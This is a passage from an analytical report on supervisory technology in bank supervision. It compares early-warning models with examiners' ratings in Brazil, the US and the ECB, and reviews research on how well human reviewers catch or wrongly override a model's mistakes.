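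Where feedback works, it can improve the model. For data from insurers and pension funds, the hub combined three methods of finding outliers. Analysts check the most extreme values and record which are real errors, and the program then adjusts the weight it gives each method. The customer tool could in principle learn from examiners' findings in the same way, but the findings would arrive slowly because examining a customer takes much longer than checking a number.

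In 2025 DNB adopted a "build-by-business" policy, which lets departments experiment with their own tools and gradually bring them into regular use. DNB reports that the hub finished 11 projects with nine divisions that year, up from seven projects with six divisions in 2024. The hub aimed for client departments to write some of the code in half of the finished projects. This sensibly protects against losing the only person who understands a tool, and the hub had considerable staff turnover in 2025. Hub staff presented the customer project at a seminar in Finland in November 2024, but the 2025 report does not mention it, so it is unclear whether examiners still use the tool.

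### How Brazil's central bank follows up an alert

The Brazilian tool is used in prudential supervision, and there is evidence on what banks did afterwards. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied it in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, using confidential data from the Central Bank of Brazil, where Van Doornik works. The central bank inspects each institution on site every one to three years, and since late 2010 it has used the tool to monitor institutions continuously between inspections.

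The tool picks out institutions, not individual loans, and covers many other indicators besides credit risk. It makes three kinds of comparison, which Degryse and colleagues illustrate with hypothetical cases:

- It compares an institution with its own past. An alert might follow a sharp fall in capital, even if capital is still above the minimum.
- It compares an institution with similar ones, and might pick out a bank whose profits are falling when those of its peers are not.
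- It checks whether the figures agree with each other, for example whether the deposits reported by a bank's branches add up to the total reported by the parent.

The exact procedures are secret, and Degryse and colleagues do not say whether the tool uses machine learning. Their study is therefore evidence about what follows an automated alert, whether or not machine learning produced it. In a separate project, the central bank uses machine learning to improve the data in its credit register, as Masunda, Peixoto and Pereira (2025) describe in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Credit Data Quality*.

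After an alert, analysts in a monitoring department write up the concern with any research they have done and formally notify the department that supervises the institution. Supervisors there collect more information from the institution and decide how to respond. They may only exchange e-mails with it, or they may visit. Half of the concerns were resolved within about 25 days, but some took far longer, which raised the average to about 50.

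Degryse and colleagues call the resulting action a "SupTech event". Of the 1,285 lenders in their sample, 204 had at least one between 2010 and 2022, and only 30 had more than one, or roughly 20 events a year in total. Either the tool raises few alerts, or staff drop many of them before contacting anyone. The study does not report the number of dropped alerts, which would show how much filtering people do.

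### What changed at the banks?

Degryse and colleagues estimated the effect using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose bad loans rise from 4.0% to 5.3% of assets at banks that had an event, and from 4.0% to 4.5% at other banks over the same period (the numbers are invented). The banks that had an event would probably have seen the smaller rise anyway, so the estimated effect is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 percentage points. The actual calculation also allowed for each bank's usual level, shocks that hit all banks in the same month, and differences in size, capital and funding. It covered the two years after a bank's first event.

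| Share of total assets | Average in the sample | Change after an event |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | 4% | +0.8 points |
| Money set aside for loan losses | 1% | +0.2 points |
| Money set aside for losses on risky loans | 3% | +0.7 points |

These are increases of about 20%. Capital, profits and total lending did not change significantly in the main estimates.

Banks also became more cautious about weak borrowers. Degryse and colleagues used the credit register to compare loans that different banks made to the same firm in the same quarter, so a fall in the firm's demand for credit could not explain the result. After an event, banks cut credit by 3–5% to firms that were behind on their payments, relative to other firms. They also charged these firms interest rates about 10% higher (for example, 22% instead of 20%) and shortened their loans by around 15%. Two earlier studies of on-site inspections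 found larger cuts, of 20% and 60%, in lending to unproductive borrowers.

The rise in bad loans seems better explained by banks reporting more honestly than by their loans getting worse. The banks downgraded their riskiest borrowers, which brought their ratings closer to those other banks gave the same firms. The rise also came almost immediately after the event, whereas loans usually go bad gradually. It faded after 15 to 18 months.

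The main difficulty is that the central bank did not choose these institutions at random. A bank whose profits are falling may be about to report more bad loans whether or not anyone contacts it. Degryse and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were diverging in the nine months before an event. Their results also held when they compared banks with similar ones, and when they left out the few events that concerned lending. These checks help, but they cannot rule out that the tool detected trouble before it reached the bad-loan figures, as an early-warning system is supposed to do.

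### Why would a bank respond without a penalty?

The events brought no fine, no publicity and no order to raise capital. Degryse and colleagues attribute the response to moral suasion: contact with supervisors teaches a bank what supervisors expect and how much they can find out, so the bank becomes more careful. Banks changed their lending even though most of the events had nothing to do with loans, which fits this explanation well.

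Other comparisons are inconclusive because the estimates are imprecise. Bad loans rose by 0.8 points after events handled by experienced supervisory teams but did not rise after those handled by inexperienced ones. Experienced supervisors may explain concerns better, but the gap could also be due to chance. The two estimates have standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points, so if they are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.5. The gap between events about breaches of rules (1.0 points) and events about inconsistent reporting (0.2 points) could also be due to chance. Banks in cities without a central bank office seemed to respond more than those in cities with one, but the estimate for banks in cities with an office is too imprecise to support any comparison.

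Banks that had no event themselves reported about 12% more bad loans after another bank in the same municipality had one. Degryse and colleagues see this as deterrence, because banks hear that the supervisor is watching. But a local downturn could produce the same pattern by weakening one bank enough to trigger an alert and increasing bad loans at its neighbours. The calculation accounted only for nationwide shocks.

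The study shows that supervisors did not have to impose a sanction to get a response. But about 60% of the events concerned breaches of rules, and a bank that hears from its supervisor about a breach knows that formal sanctions could follow if it does nothing. The study therefore does not show that the same e-mail would work if it came from an authority without the power to impose sanctions.

### Was it the tool or the supervisors?

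In the study by Degryse and colleagues, every event combined an automated alert, an analyst's report and contact with a supervisor, and the comparison group had no event. The estimates therefore measure the combined effect of all three. The subtitle of their shorter account, *Technological Innovation in Bank Supervision* (2025), is "How SupTech Disciplines Bank Risk-Taking", which credits the technology with more than the study can support. The result for experienced teams hints that the people mattered, but it is uncertain, and those teams may also have been given different cases.

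The study also does not show what supervisors would have done without the tool. They might have found the same banks by reading the returns themselves, or at the next inspection a year or two later. In that case, the tool only helped them find the banks sooner, which could still be valuable.

An authority could separate the two effects with an experiment. It could act at once on a random half of its less urgent alerts and wait three months before acting on the rest. The difference between the two groups would show the effect of supervisory action at banks the tool had flagged. The authority could also have supervisors contact some randomly chosen banks that had no alert, and compare them with similar banks left alone. If reported bad loans rose as much at the contacted banks as at the ones with alerts, supervisory contact would explain the rise, and the tool would be little better than random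 selection at choosing which banks to contact.

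## Do supervisors foresee trouble better than models?

Examiners give every US bank a CAMELS rating after an on-site inspection, and every bank files public quarterly accounts, called Call Reports, that researchers can feed into a model. When a bank fails, researchers can check whether the rating or the accounts gave the better warning. The answer depends mostly on how old the rating is and how far ahead the forecast is made.

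### Two American warning systems

The Federal Reserve monitors banks between inspections with a system called SEER (System for Estimating Examination Ratings). It consists of two models, which Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan (2002) describe in *Could a CAMELS Downgrade Model Improve Off-Site Surveillance?* One estimates the probability that, within two years, a bank will fail or its tangible capital will fall below 2% of its assets. The other estimates the rating examiners would give the bank if they inspected it now. Staff in Washington ran both models every quarter and sent the results to the 12 regional Reserve Banks. Any bank that either model flagged got closer scrutiny.

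In 2002 the Fed's failure model was still fitted to data ending in 1991, because too few banks had failed since then to refit it. The Fed could refit the rating model every quarter. But the failure model had the advantage that when a bank's predicted risk rose, analysts knew the bank's figures had changed and not the formula.

Supervisors already knew about many of the problems SEER flagged. Of the 58 banks that failed from 1993 to 1998, 53 had an unsatisfactory rating (3 or worse) at least a year before failing. Gilbert and colleagues therefore built a model just to predict which banks with a good rating (1 or 2) would fall to 3 or worse. In tests covering 1992 to 1998, its watch lists were only slightly better than SEER's.

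The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, built its own system to predict these downgrades, called SCOR (Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating). Collier, Forbush and colleagues (2003) describe it in *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring*. Each quarter, SCOR estimates how the ratings examiners gave over the past year relate to 12 ratios from the banks' accounts a year earlier, then applies that relationship to the latest accounts. For one hypothetical bank with a good rating, it gives a 3.2% chance of a 1 at the next examination, a 55.0% chance of a 2, and a 41.8% chance of something worse.

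The FDIC flagged any bank with at least a 35% chance of a downgrade. A case manager reviewed each flagged bank and could bring forward an examination. The system compared the bank with a typical 2-rated one to show which ratios were responsible. For one hypothetical bank, low income accounted for 29% of the difference and loans that had stopped earning interest for 28%. The threshold was 30% in 1999, but the FDIC raised it when a weakening economy produced more alerts than its staff could review, which made the system less sensitive as more banks were getting into difficulty.

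The FDIC tested SCOR on past examinations that took place four to six months after the accounts it used. The percentages below come from adding up the yearly counts:

| Date of accounts | Downgrades missed | Other banks flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1992 | 43% | 9% | 39% |
| 1993–2002 | 84% | 1.4% | 25% |

SCOR became much worse at finding downgrades after the banking crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Part of the reason is its fixed threshold, which few banks reach when most are healthy. The reasons for downgrades probably changed too. In a crisis, examiners downgrade banks for bad loans and low profits, which appear in the accounts. In good years, they more often object to loose lending standards or weak internal controls, which may not affect the accounts for some time.

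Models have more trouble when a bank's accounts are false. SCOR gave extremely good ratings to BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone, both of which had badly misstated their condition. Examiners discovered the fraud at both banks.

However, these error rates count a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the examiners. *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?* tested similar models on low-risk community banks and found that both error rates were generally in the low to mid-30 percent range. But many of the banks that the models flagged and examiners did not downgrade looked risky in hindsight, so some of the false alarms may have been the examiners' mistakes.

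### How quickly does a rating go out of date?

A fairer test uses actual failures, which don't depend on an examiner's opinion in the same way. Cole and Gunther (1998) ran such a test in *Predicting Bank Failures* and concluded that a rating loses much of its value from the second or third quarter after examiners assign it. An earlier version, *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995), gives the detailed figures.

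Their model closely resembled SEER's failure model and used seven ratios, including capital, income and overdue loans. They fitted it to accounts from the end of 1985 and the failures that followed, then used accounts from the end of 1987 to predict which banks would fail between April 1988 and March 1990. They ranked the banks from worst to best twice, once by rating and once by the model's prediction, and counted how many of the failures were in the worst 10% of each list.

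| Ratings included | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| From the last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| From the last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| From the last four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All, however old | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Recent ratings identified failures slightly better than the model did, but old ratings were much worse. Among the 2,008 banks whose ratings used data from 1986 or earlier, the ratings caught 59% of failures and the model caught 95%. The model was more accurate overall mainly because it had new figures for every bank every quarter.

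Of the 9,880 banks, 244 failed. The 988 banks that the model ranked in the worst 10% included about 215 that failed and 773 that survived, so the model missed 12% of failing banks and flagged 8% of survivors. The worst 10% by the ratings included about 181 banks that failed and 807 that survived.

Ratings were at some disadvantage in this test. Examiners use them to summarise a bank's condition, not to predict failure, and there are only five grades. To rank banks within a grade, Cole and Gunther had to average each bank's category marks, which examiners never intended. Supervisors also try to rescue the banks they rate worst, and when they succeed, the rating looks like a false alarm.

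Very old ratings are rarer now because a 1991 law requires an inspection every 12 months, or every 18 months for small, healthy banks. But a bank on a 12-month cycle still has a rating more than six months old about half the time, and one on an 18-month cycle about two-thirds of the time. During those periods, the supervisor should probably trust a model that uses the bank's latest accounts more than the rating from its last inspection.

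### One year ahead and five years ahead

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), by two Federal Reserve economists and one from MIT, is the most thorough recent comparison. They had supervisors' confidential ratings from 2000 to 2023 for around 10,000 banks, about 550 of which failed. They predicted failure from the ratings alone, from a few figures in the public accounts, and from both together. The accounting figures were income, reliance on time deposits (a relatively expensive source of funding) and lending growth over three years. All the models also included the bank's age.

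The table shows how well each set of predictors ranked the banks, measured by the AUC. Each prediction used only data from earlier years, as a real forecast would.

| When the bank failed | Ratings | Accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 96.0% | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| In two to three years | 76.2% | 83.2% | 85.8% |
| In four to five years | 65.6% | 77.8% | 79.0% |

Examiners predicted bank failures slightly better than models in the last year before failure, but much worse over longer horizons. Four to five years ahead, even loan growth alone (73.8%) was a better predictor than examiners' ratings.

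Supervisors' ratings show that they often recognise trouble late. In the last year before failure, 70% of observations had the worst rating, 5, and only 7% had a 1 ("strong") or 2 ("satisfactory"). Over the last five years before failure, including that final year, 52% had a 1 or 2. If the observations were spread evenly across the five years, about 63% of those in the first four years had a 1 or 2.

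Correia and colleagues took the one-year result as evidence that supervisors are well informed. Tomy (2026), an accounting researcher at the University of Chicago who discussed the paper at a conference, called it "a low bar". Simple accounting ratios have predicted corporate bankruptcy a year ahead since the 1960s. Examiners may also wait until a bank's failure is obvious to everybody before giving it a 5, partly to protect their reputations. Supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank, so a rating of 5 is partly a forecast of their own decision.

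Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) described ratings as "reactive, rather than proactive" in slides for the same conference. Fast lending growth is the clearest example. Banks whose lending had grown fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings were hardly worse than other banks' ratings. Examiners may underestimate the danger while profits are good, or they may see it but hesitate to act, because holding back a fast-growing bank that turns out to be sound is costly and unpopular.

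Banks' accounts were a good guide to failure long before modern supervision. *Failing Banks*, by the same three economists, covers about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. A bank in the worst 5% for both insolvency risk and reliance on expensive funding had a more than 25% chance of failing within three years, 10 to 25 times the average. The figures needed to calculate this risk were public, but depositors and supervisors both seem to have reacted slowly.

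A model built on accounts still depends on examiners, because they make the accounts more accurate. Banks often correct their figures just after an inspection, and these corrections can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. If supervisors inspected less and relied more on a model, its data might get worse. One check suggests that the model doesn't need the corrections themselves to predict failure. A simpler accounts model had a one-year AUC of 93.3%, and 92.9% when the researchers excluded revisions to the data. But the model may still need inspections, since banks may report more carefully when they expect one.

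In a revised abstract, Correia and colleagues no longer state that supervisors anticipate most bank failures. They now emphasise that supervisors close banks based on hard information about capital, and that supervision partly produces this information by forcing banks to recognise losses.

### Would another examiner have given the same rating?

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting some US banks, so researchers can compare two authorities' opinions of the same bank. In a 2014 study that Correia and colleagues build on, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners were systematically tougher, downgrading banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The turns follow a fixed schedule, so the gap cannot be due to federal examiners getting the weaker banks.

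State examiners may be more lenient because they care about local jobs and credit. Whatever the reason, a bank's rating depends partly on which authority's turn it is to examine it. This doesn't show which authority is right. A tough examiner may catch more failing banks by giving every bank worse ratings, just as a model catches more when its threshold for flagging a bank is lowered.

Individual examiners also differ. Tomy summarises a study by Beyhaghi, Chae, Curti and Gerlach, who predicted ratings from public financial data and examined the variation this left unexplained. They attributed 20–30% of the variation in ratings to the examiner. Some of this variation is valuable. According to Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary for the same conference, examiners add insight that is not public, and their ratings are more informative when they inspect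 on site and are based near the bank. But Tomy points out that the unexplained variation also includes random noise and the effect of any financial data missing from the prediction. The whole 20–30% therefore cannot be treated as either expertise or inconsistency.

A model gives two banks with the same figures the same score, even if one has a chief executive who ignores the risk department. Such weaknesses matter for early warning because shortcomings in governance and business models "often precede financial distress", according to the Financial Stability Institute's *2025 in review*.

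### Seeing a problem and failing to act on it

A better model can help supervisors who have missed a problem, but it does little when they have seen the problem and not acted. Studies of failed banks often do not separate these two failures, although they need different remedies.

Supervisors usually acted before the bank failures that Correia and colleagues studied. In the last year before failure, they began a new examination an average of 177 days after the previous one, compared with 415 days for all banks. They had taken public enforcement action against more than 80% of the banks that failed, compared with 35% of the others. However, only about a quarter of the failed banks had faced the most drastic kind, Prompt Corrective Action, which the law requires when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Banks often reach these levels too late for intervention to help. Only 21% of failing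 banks were critically short of capital in the last year before failure, rising to 58% in the last quarter.

To measure whether tougher action would have made a difference, the researchers used the alternating inspections. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it was largely a matter of chance whether a bank's next inspection was the turn of a federal or a state examiner. The banks due for a federal inspection had been almost identical to the others at the end of 2007, with the same average rating, capital and bad loans. The main comparison covered 3,610 banks, and estimated the effect of at least one federal inspection in the next 18 months:

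- Banks under stricter supervision were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis. The average for the whole group was 3.4%.
- Those that failed did so about a year sooner.
- Their failures cost the FDIC less, by about 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average cost of about 23%.
- Total lending at these banks grew by 5.8 percentage points less from 2008 to 2013.

Some of this came from better information, since the stricter examiners made banks admit more losses. But the study also implies that one set of supervisors left weak banks open that another set would have closed, and a more accurate forecast would not have removed that difference. Stricter supervision is not always better, because the fall in lending affected sound borrowers too. The cost estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 116 failures. Tomy adds that the results show the effect of strict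 supervision, not of supervision in general.

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, is the best-known recent case. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. In March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed. Correia and colleagues give its supervisory CAMELS rating as 2, or "satisfactory".

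Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its own review, which was published that April and found both kinds of failure. Supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank became as it grew. When they did find weaknesses, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had criticised its liquidity management in late 2021, more than a year before the run.

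A standard model might have been no better at detecting the danger. Accounting rules allowed the bank to value many of its bonds at what it had paid for them, so most of the losses didn't reduce its reported capital. A model using income and capital would probably have classed it as sound. The bank disclosed both the losses and the uninsured deposits in its accounts, but a model's weighting of such figures is based on earlier failures, and few recent ones had begun this way. Supervisors can quickly add a simple rule about a new risk, such as a limit on uninsured deposits, whereas a statistical model can't account for the risk until it has caused enough banks to fail. Gilbert and colleagues had made this general point two decades earlier.

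After the review, the Fed promised to re-examine how it supervises liquidity risk, starting with uninsured deposits (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The FDIC reached a similar conclusion about Signature Bank, which failed days later, and suggested more guidance for examiners on banks that rely too heavily on such deposits. These changes should help supervisors see the next case sooner, but they would not have closed the 31 findings. Closing those required someone to set a deadline and penalize the bank for missing it.

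### The ECB's limited override

If recent accounts are more useful for some judgements and examiners for others, an authority could start with a formula and let people correct its result within limits. The ECB does this in its annual review, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, which covers the large banks it supervises. It scores each bank's business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk).

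For many of these risks, supervisors first collect data, and a formula turns a set of indicators into a starting score. Supervisors then adjust that score using what they know about the bank, which the ECB calls "constrained judgement". Under its published methodology, they can improve the score by at most one grade or worsen it by at most two. These limits predate the overhaul of the whole review that the ECB began in 2024.

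| Formula's score | Scores that supervisors may give |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 |

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the formula averages three indicators of credit risk. A bank scores 2 for its share of bad loans, 3 for the money it has set aside against them, and 1 for new late payments, so its starting score is 2. Inspectors then find that the bank has been renewing loans to property developers who cannot repay, which keeps those loans out of the bad-loan figures. Supervisors can worsen the score to 3 or even 4.

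At another bank, the formula gives a 4 because the bank has just bought a portfolio of bad loans at a very low price, with a government guarantee against further losses. Supervisors may think a 2 is right, but the limits on their adjustments let them improve the score only to 3.

The rule is looser than it sounds, since it excludes only 4 of the 16 possible combinations of formula score and final score. In three of those four, the final score is much better than the formula score. The rule therefore mainly stops a supervisor from giving a good score to a bank with very poor figures, whether out of sympathy, local loyalty or pressure from the bank. That makes sense if missing a weak bank is worse than being too hard on a sound one. But it offers little help with a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, where the figures look good, because it allows supervisors to worsen the score but doesn't require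 them to.

The FDIC reverses the roles of model and examiner when it prices deposit insurance for small banks that it has insured for at least five years. Under a rule called *Assessments*, a statistical model that estimates the chance of failure over three years determines the price, and the examiners' CAMELS rating sets a minimum and a maximum. This arrangement suits a price, which has to be consistent across thousands of banks, better than it would suit a decision about what a particular bank should do.

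There appears to be no published test of whether the ECB's adjustments make its scores more accurate. The nearest evidence is from Correia and colleagues, who also measured how often alerts were right when the threshold for an alert was set so high that a model caught only 10% of the next year's failures. Alerts were right 28% of the time with examiners' ratings alone, 30% with accounts alone and 50% with both. This gain is much bigger than the gain in AUC, which hardly changes when a model improves only at the top of a list of mostly healthy banks. Examiners evidently knew things that were not in the accounts, and their ratings didn't make full use of the accounts.

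That result supports combining the two, but it doesn't support any particular limit on overrides. The researchers' model weighted the ratings to best fit past failures. A supervisor who adjusts a single score has no such guide, and may give too much weight to a persuasive meeting with the bank's management.

The ECB could test its limits by comparing the formula's scores and the final scores with what happened to the banks over the next two or three years. Improved scores would be the most informative. If banks that supervisors had moved from 3 to 2 later got into trouble as often as those they left at 3, the improvements would have added no information. Worsened scores are harder to judge, because a bank with a worse score gets more attention and may recover as a result.

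## Do people catch a model's mistakes?

A rule such as the ECB's limited override helps only if supervisors change the scores that are wrong and leave the others alone. Most calls for a human in the loop assume that people will do this. Marlene Amstad, who chairs the Swiss regulator FINMA, wants a human in the loop for all significant interventions, according to an opinion article in American Banker.

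Reviewers can trust a model too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. An analyst might demand a recovery plan from a sound bank because the model flagged it (an error of commission), or overlook a weak bank because the model didn't flag it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, which leads analysts to dismiss correct alerts.

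### Radiologists who followed bad advice

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for automation bias. Each radiologist sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories and saw a suggested category for each, supposedly from a new AI product that did not actually exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

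| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Good advice may explain part of the gap by raising accuracy on the other cases. Also, few real products would be flawless at first and then wrong 30% of the time.

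Later studies mostly found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They switched from their initial answer to the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected 29 mistakes but introduced 38 new ones (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make these new mistakes more frequent, but they were larger. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly swayed inexperienced readers and had no visible effect on very experienced ones, though only nine people took part.

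Bank supervisors may be less prone to automation bias than the people in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine tested online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs.

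But a model's mistakes can still mislead experts who have been trained to question it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases, and scored 14 percentage points lower than the group that received unaltered recommendations.

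### Students who rejected good advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran the best-known experiments on the opposite mistake. In the first, 361 people, mostly of student age, predicted how well past business students had done on their course, using the same eight facts about each student as a statistical model. Participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, made 15 of their own, did both, or did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

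On those ten students, the model was off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it do better than they did. Their confidence in the model was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen nothing. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

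In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people produced diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. This may be sensible rather than biased, since a tool that fails half the time deserves less trust.

Analysts who handle early-warning alerts see mostly false alarms. In the calm banking system described earlier, where 2% of banks are distressed, only about one alert in 21 is correct, so an analyst who dismissed every alert would be right about 95% of the time. Research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the answer, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied forecasting. If that pattern holds in supervision, analysts would trust a tool that finds errors in banks' returns too much and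 one that predicts distress too little.

### When do people and AI do better together?

A reviewer who corrects some mistakes may also change some correct answers to wrong ones, so the useful measure is the net result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The figures below are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations.

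| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People clearly did better with AI's help than without it. But on average, an organisation would have got better results by using either people or AI alone, whichever performed better. This comparison slightly understates how well the two work together, because the better performer in a small experiment was sometimes just lucky.

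The average also hides a large difference. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
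| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't and so override the AI when it is right.

This suggests that the value of reviewing a model's predictions of bank failure depends on how far ahead they look. American examiners' ratings were slightly better than a model based on banks' accounts in the last year before failure, but much worse four or five years ahead. Analysts should therefore have more success correcting short-term alerts than long-term forecasts. The comparison with experiments is loose, because examiners know things about a bank that are not in its accounts, whereas people in experiments often see only the model's inputs.

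The 2026 analysis is limited because only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies that divided the work this way may have differed in other ways too.

There are counter-examples, such as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and improved even on questions that it could not solve by itself. But GPT-4o is much weaker than current models. As models improve, people will lower the score on more tasks, as they did with the hotel reviews, unless they have information that the model lacks.

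### The call screeners who ignored faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a model's mistakes on the job comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its call screeners a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be reported again or removed from home. Screeners decided which calls to investigate. If the removal score was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

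The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model wrong data, so some of the scores on screen were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done:

- Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest.
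- Once investigated, more than half of those underscored calls led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.
- Screeners investigated 66% of all calls marked as needing approval to drop, but only 57% of those that the fault had marked wrongly.

They investigated 58% of the highest-risk calls before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, so they had not simply ignored it.

They were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Below the top band, an inflated score made little difference to what they did. They may have looked harder for scores that were too low because those could leave a child in danger, while a score that was too high led only to an unnecessary visit. Most of the errors were also small, and the "correct" score was only what the model would have produced with the right data.

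De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners were helped to catch the tool's mistakes by hearing the call themselves, being able to look up the correct records and having learned the job before the tool arrived. A bank analyst is in a similar position when a return contains a typing error. But if a model gives too little weight to a new kind of loan, the data are correct, so the analyst has no discrepancy to notice. Analysts who have only ever worked with the model may also miss errors that today's staff would catch.

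### Auditors and bankers

No published experiment appears to test whether bank supervisors notice a model's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from auditors, who also have to challenge a company's own figures. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted an estimate by a client's management. Auditors who got it from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who got it from a human specialist. The gap was largest when management had used relatively objective inputs. A supervisor might similarly press a bank less hard over a model's finding than over a colleague's.

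In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some got advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals followed both AIs equally readily, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

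*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over an AI's investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice.

### Can a human reviewer make a bad tool look safe?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green's argument has three steps:

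1. People are bad at this job. They struggle to judge which predictions are accurate, and their overrides usually make decisions worse. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.
2. The requirement therefore gives false reassurance. An agency adopts a tool that it would not trust on its own, because a person will be checking it.
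3. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who checked and not on those who chose the tool.

Green's example of the third step is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial-recognition system matched the wrong man. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also points to an old irony of automation, that agencies adopt models because they predict better than staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

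The best reply is that a reviewer with separate information can catch a model's mistakes more easily than one who has only the prediction to go on. In Allegheny County, the screeners had the call and the records to check against. A bank supervisor can ask for the loan files, phone the finance director or send in an inspector. An early-warning alert only starts an inquiry, so a mistake at this stage is also easier to reverse than a prison sentence based on a risk score.

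This reply answers the first step better than the other two. An authority could still keep a poor model for years on the grounds that analysts check everything, and blame an analyst for missing a failing bank among hundreds of false alarms. Green would keep human review, but he wants agencies to show that it works before they rely on it, and to publish their reasons for adopting the tool and get them approved. For a confidential supervisory model, a parliamentary committee or an auditor could give that approval.

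### When does review become a formality?

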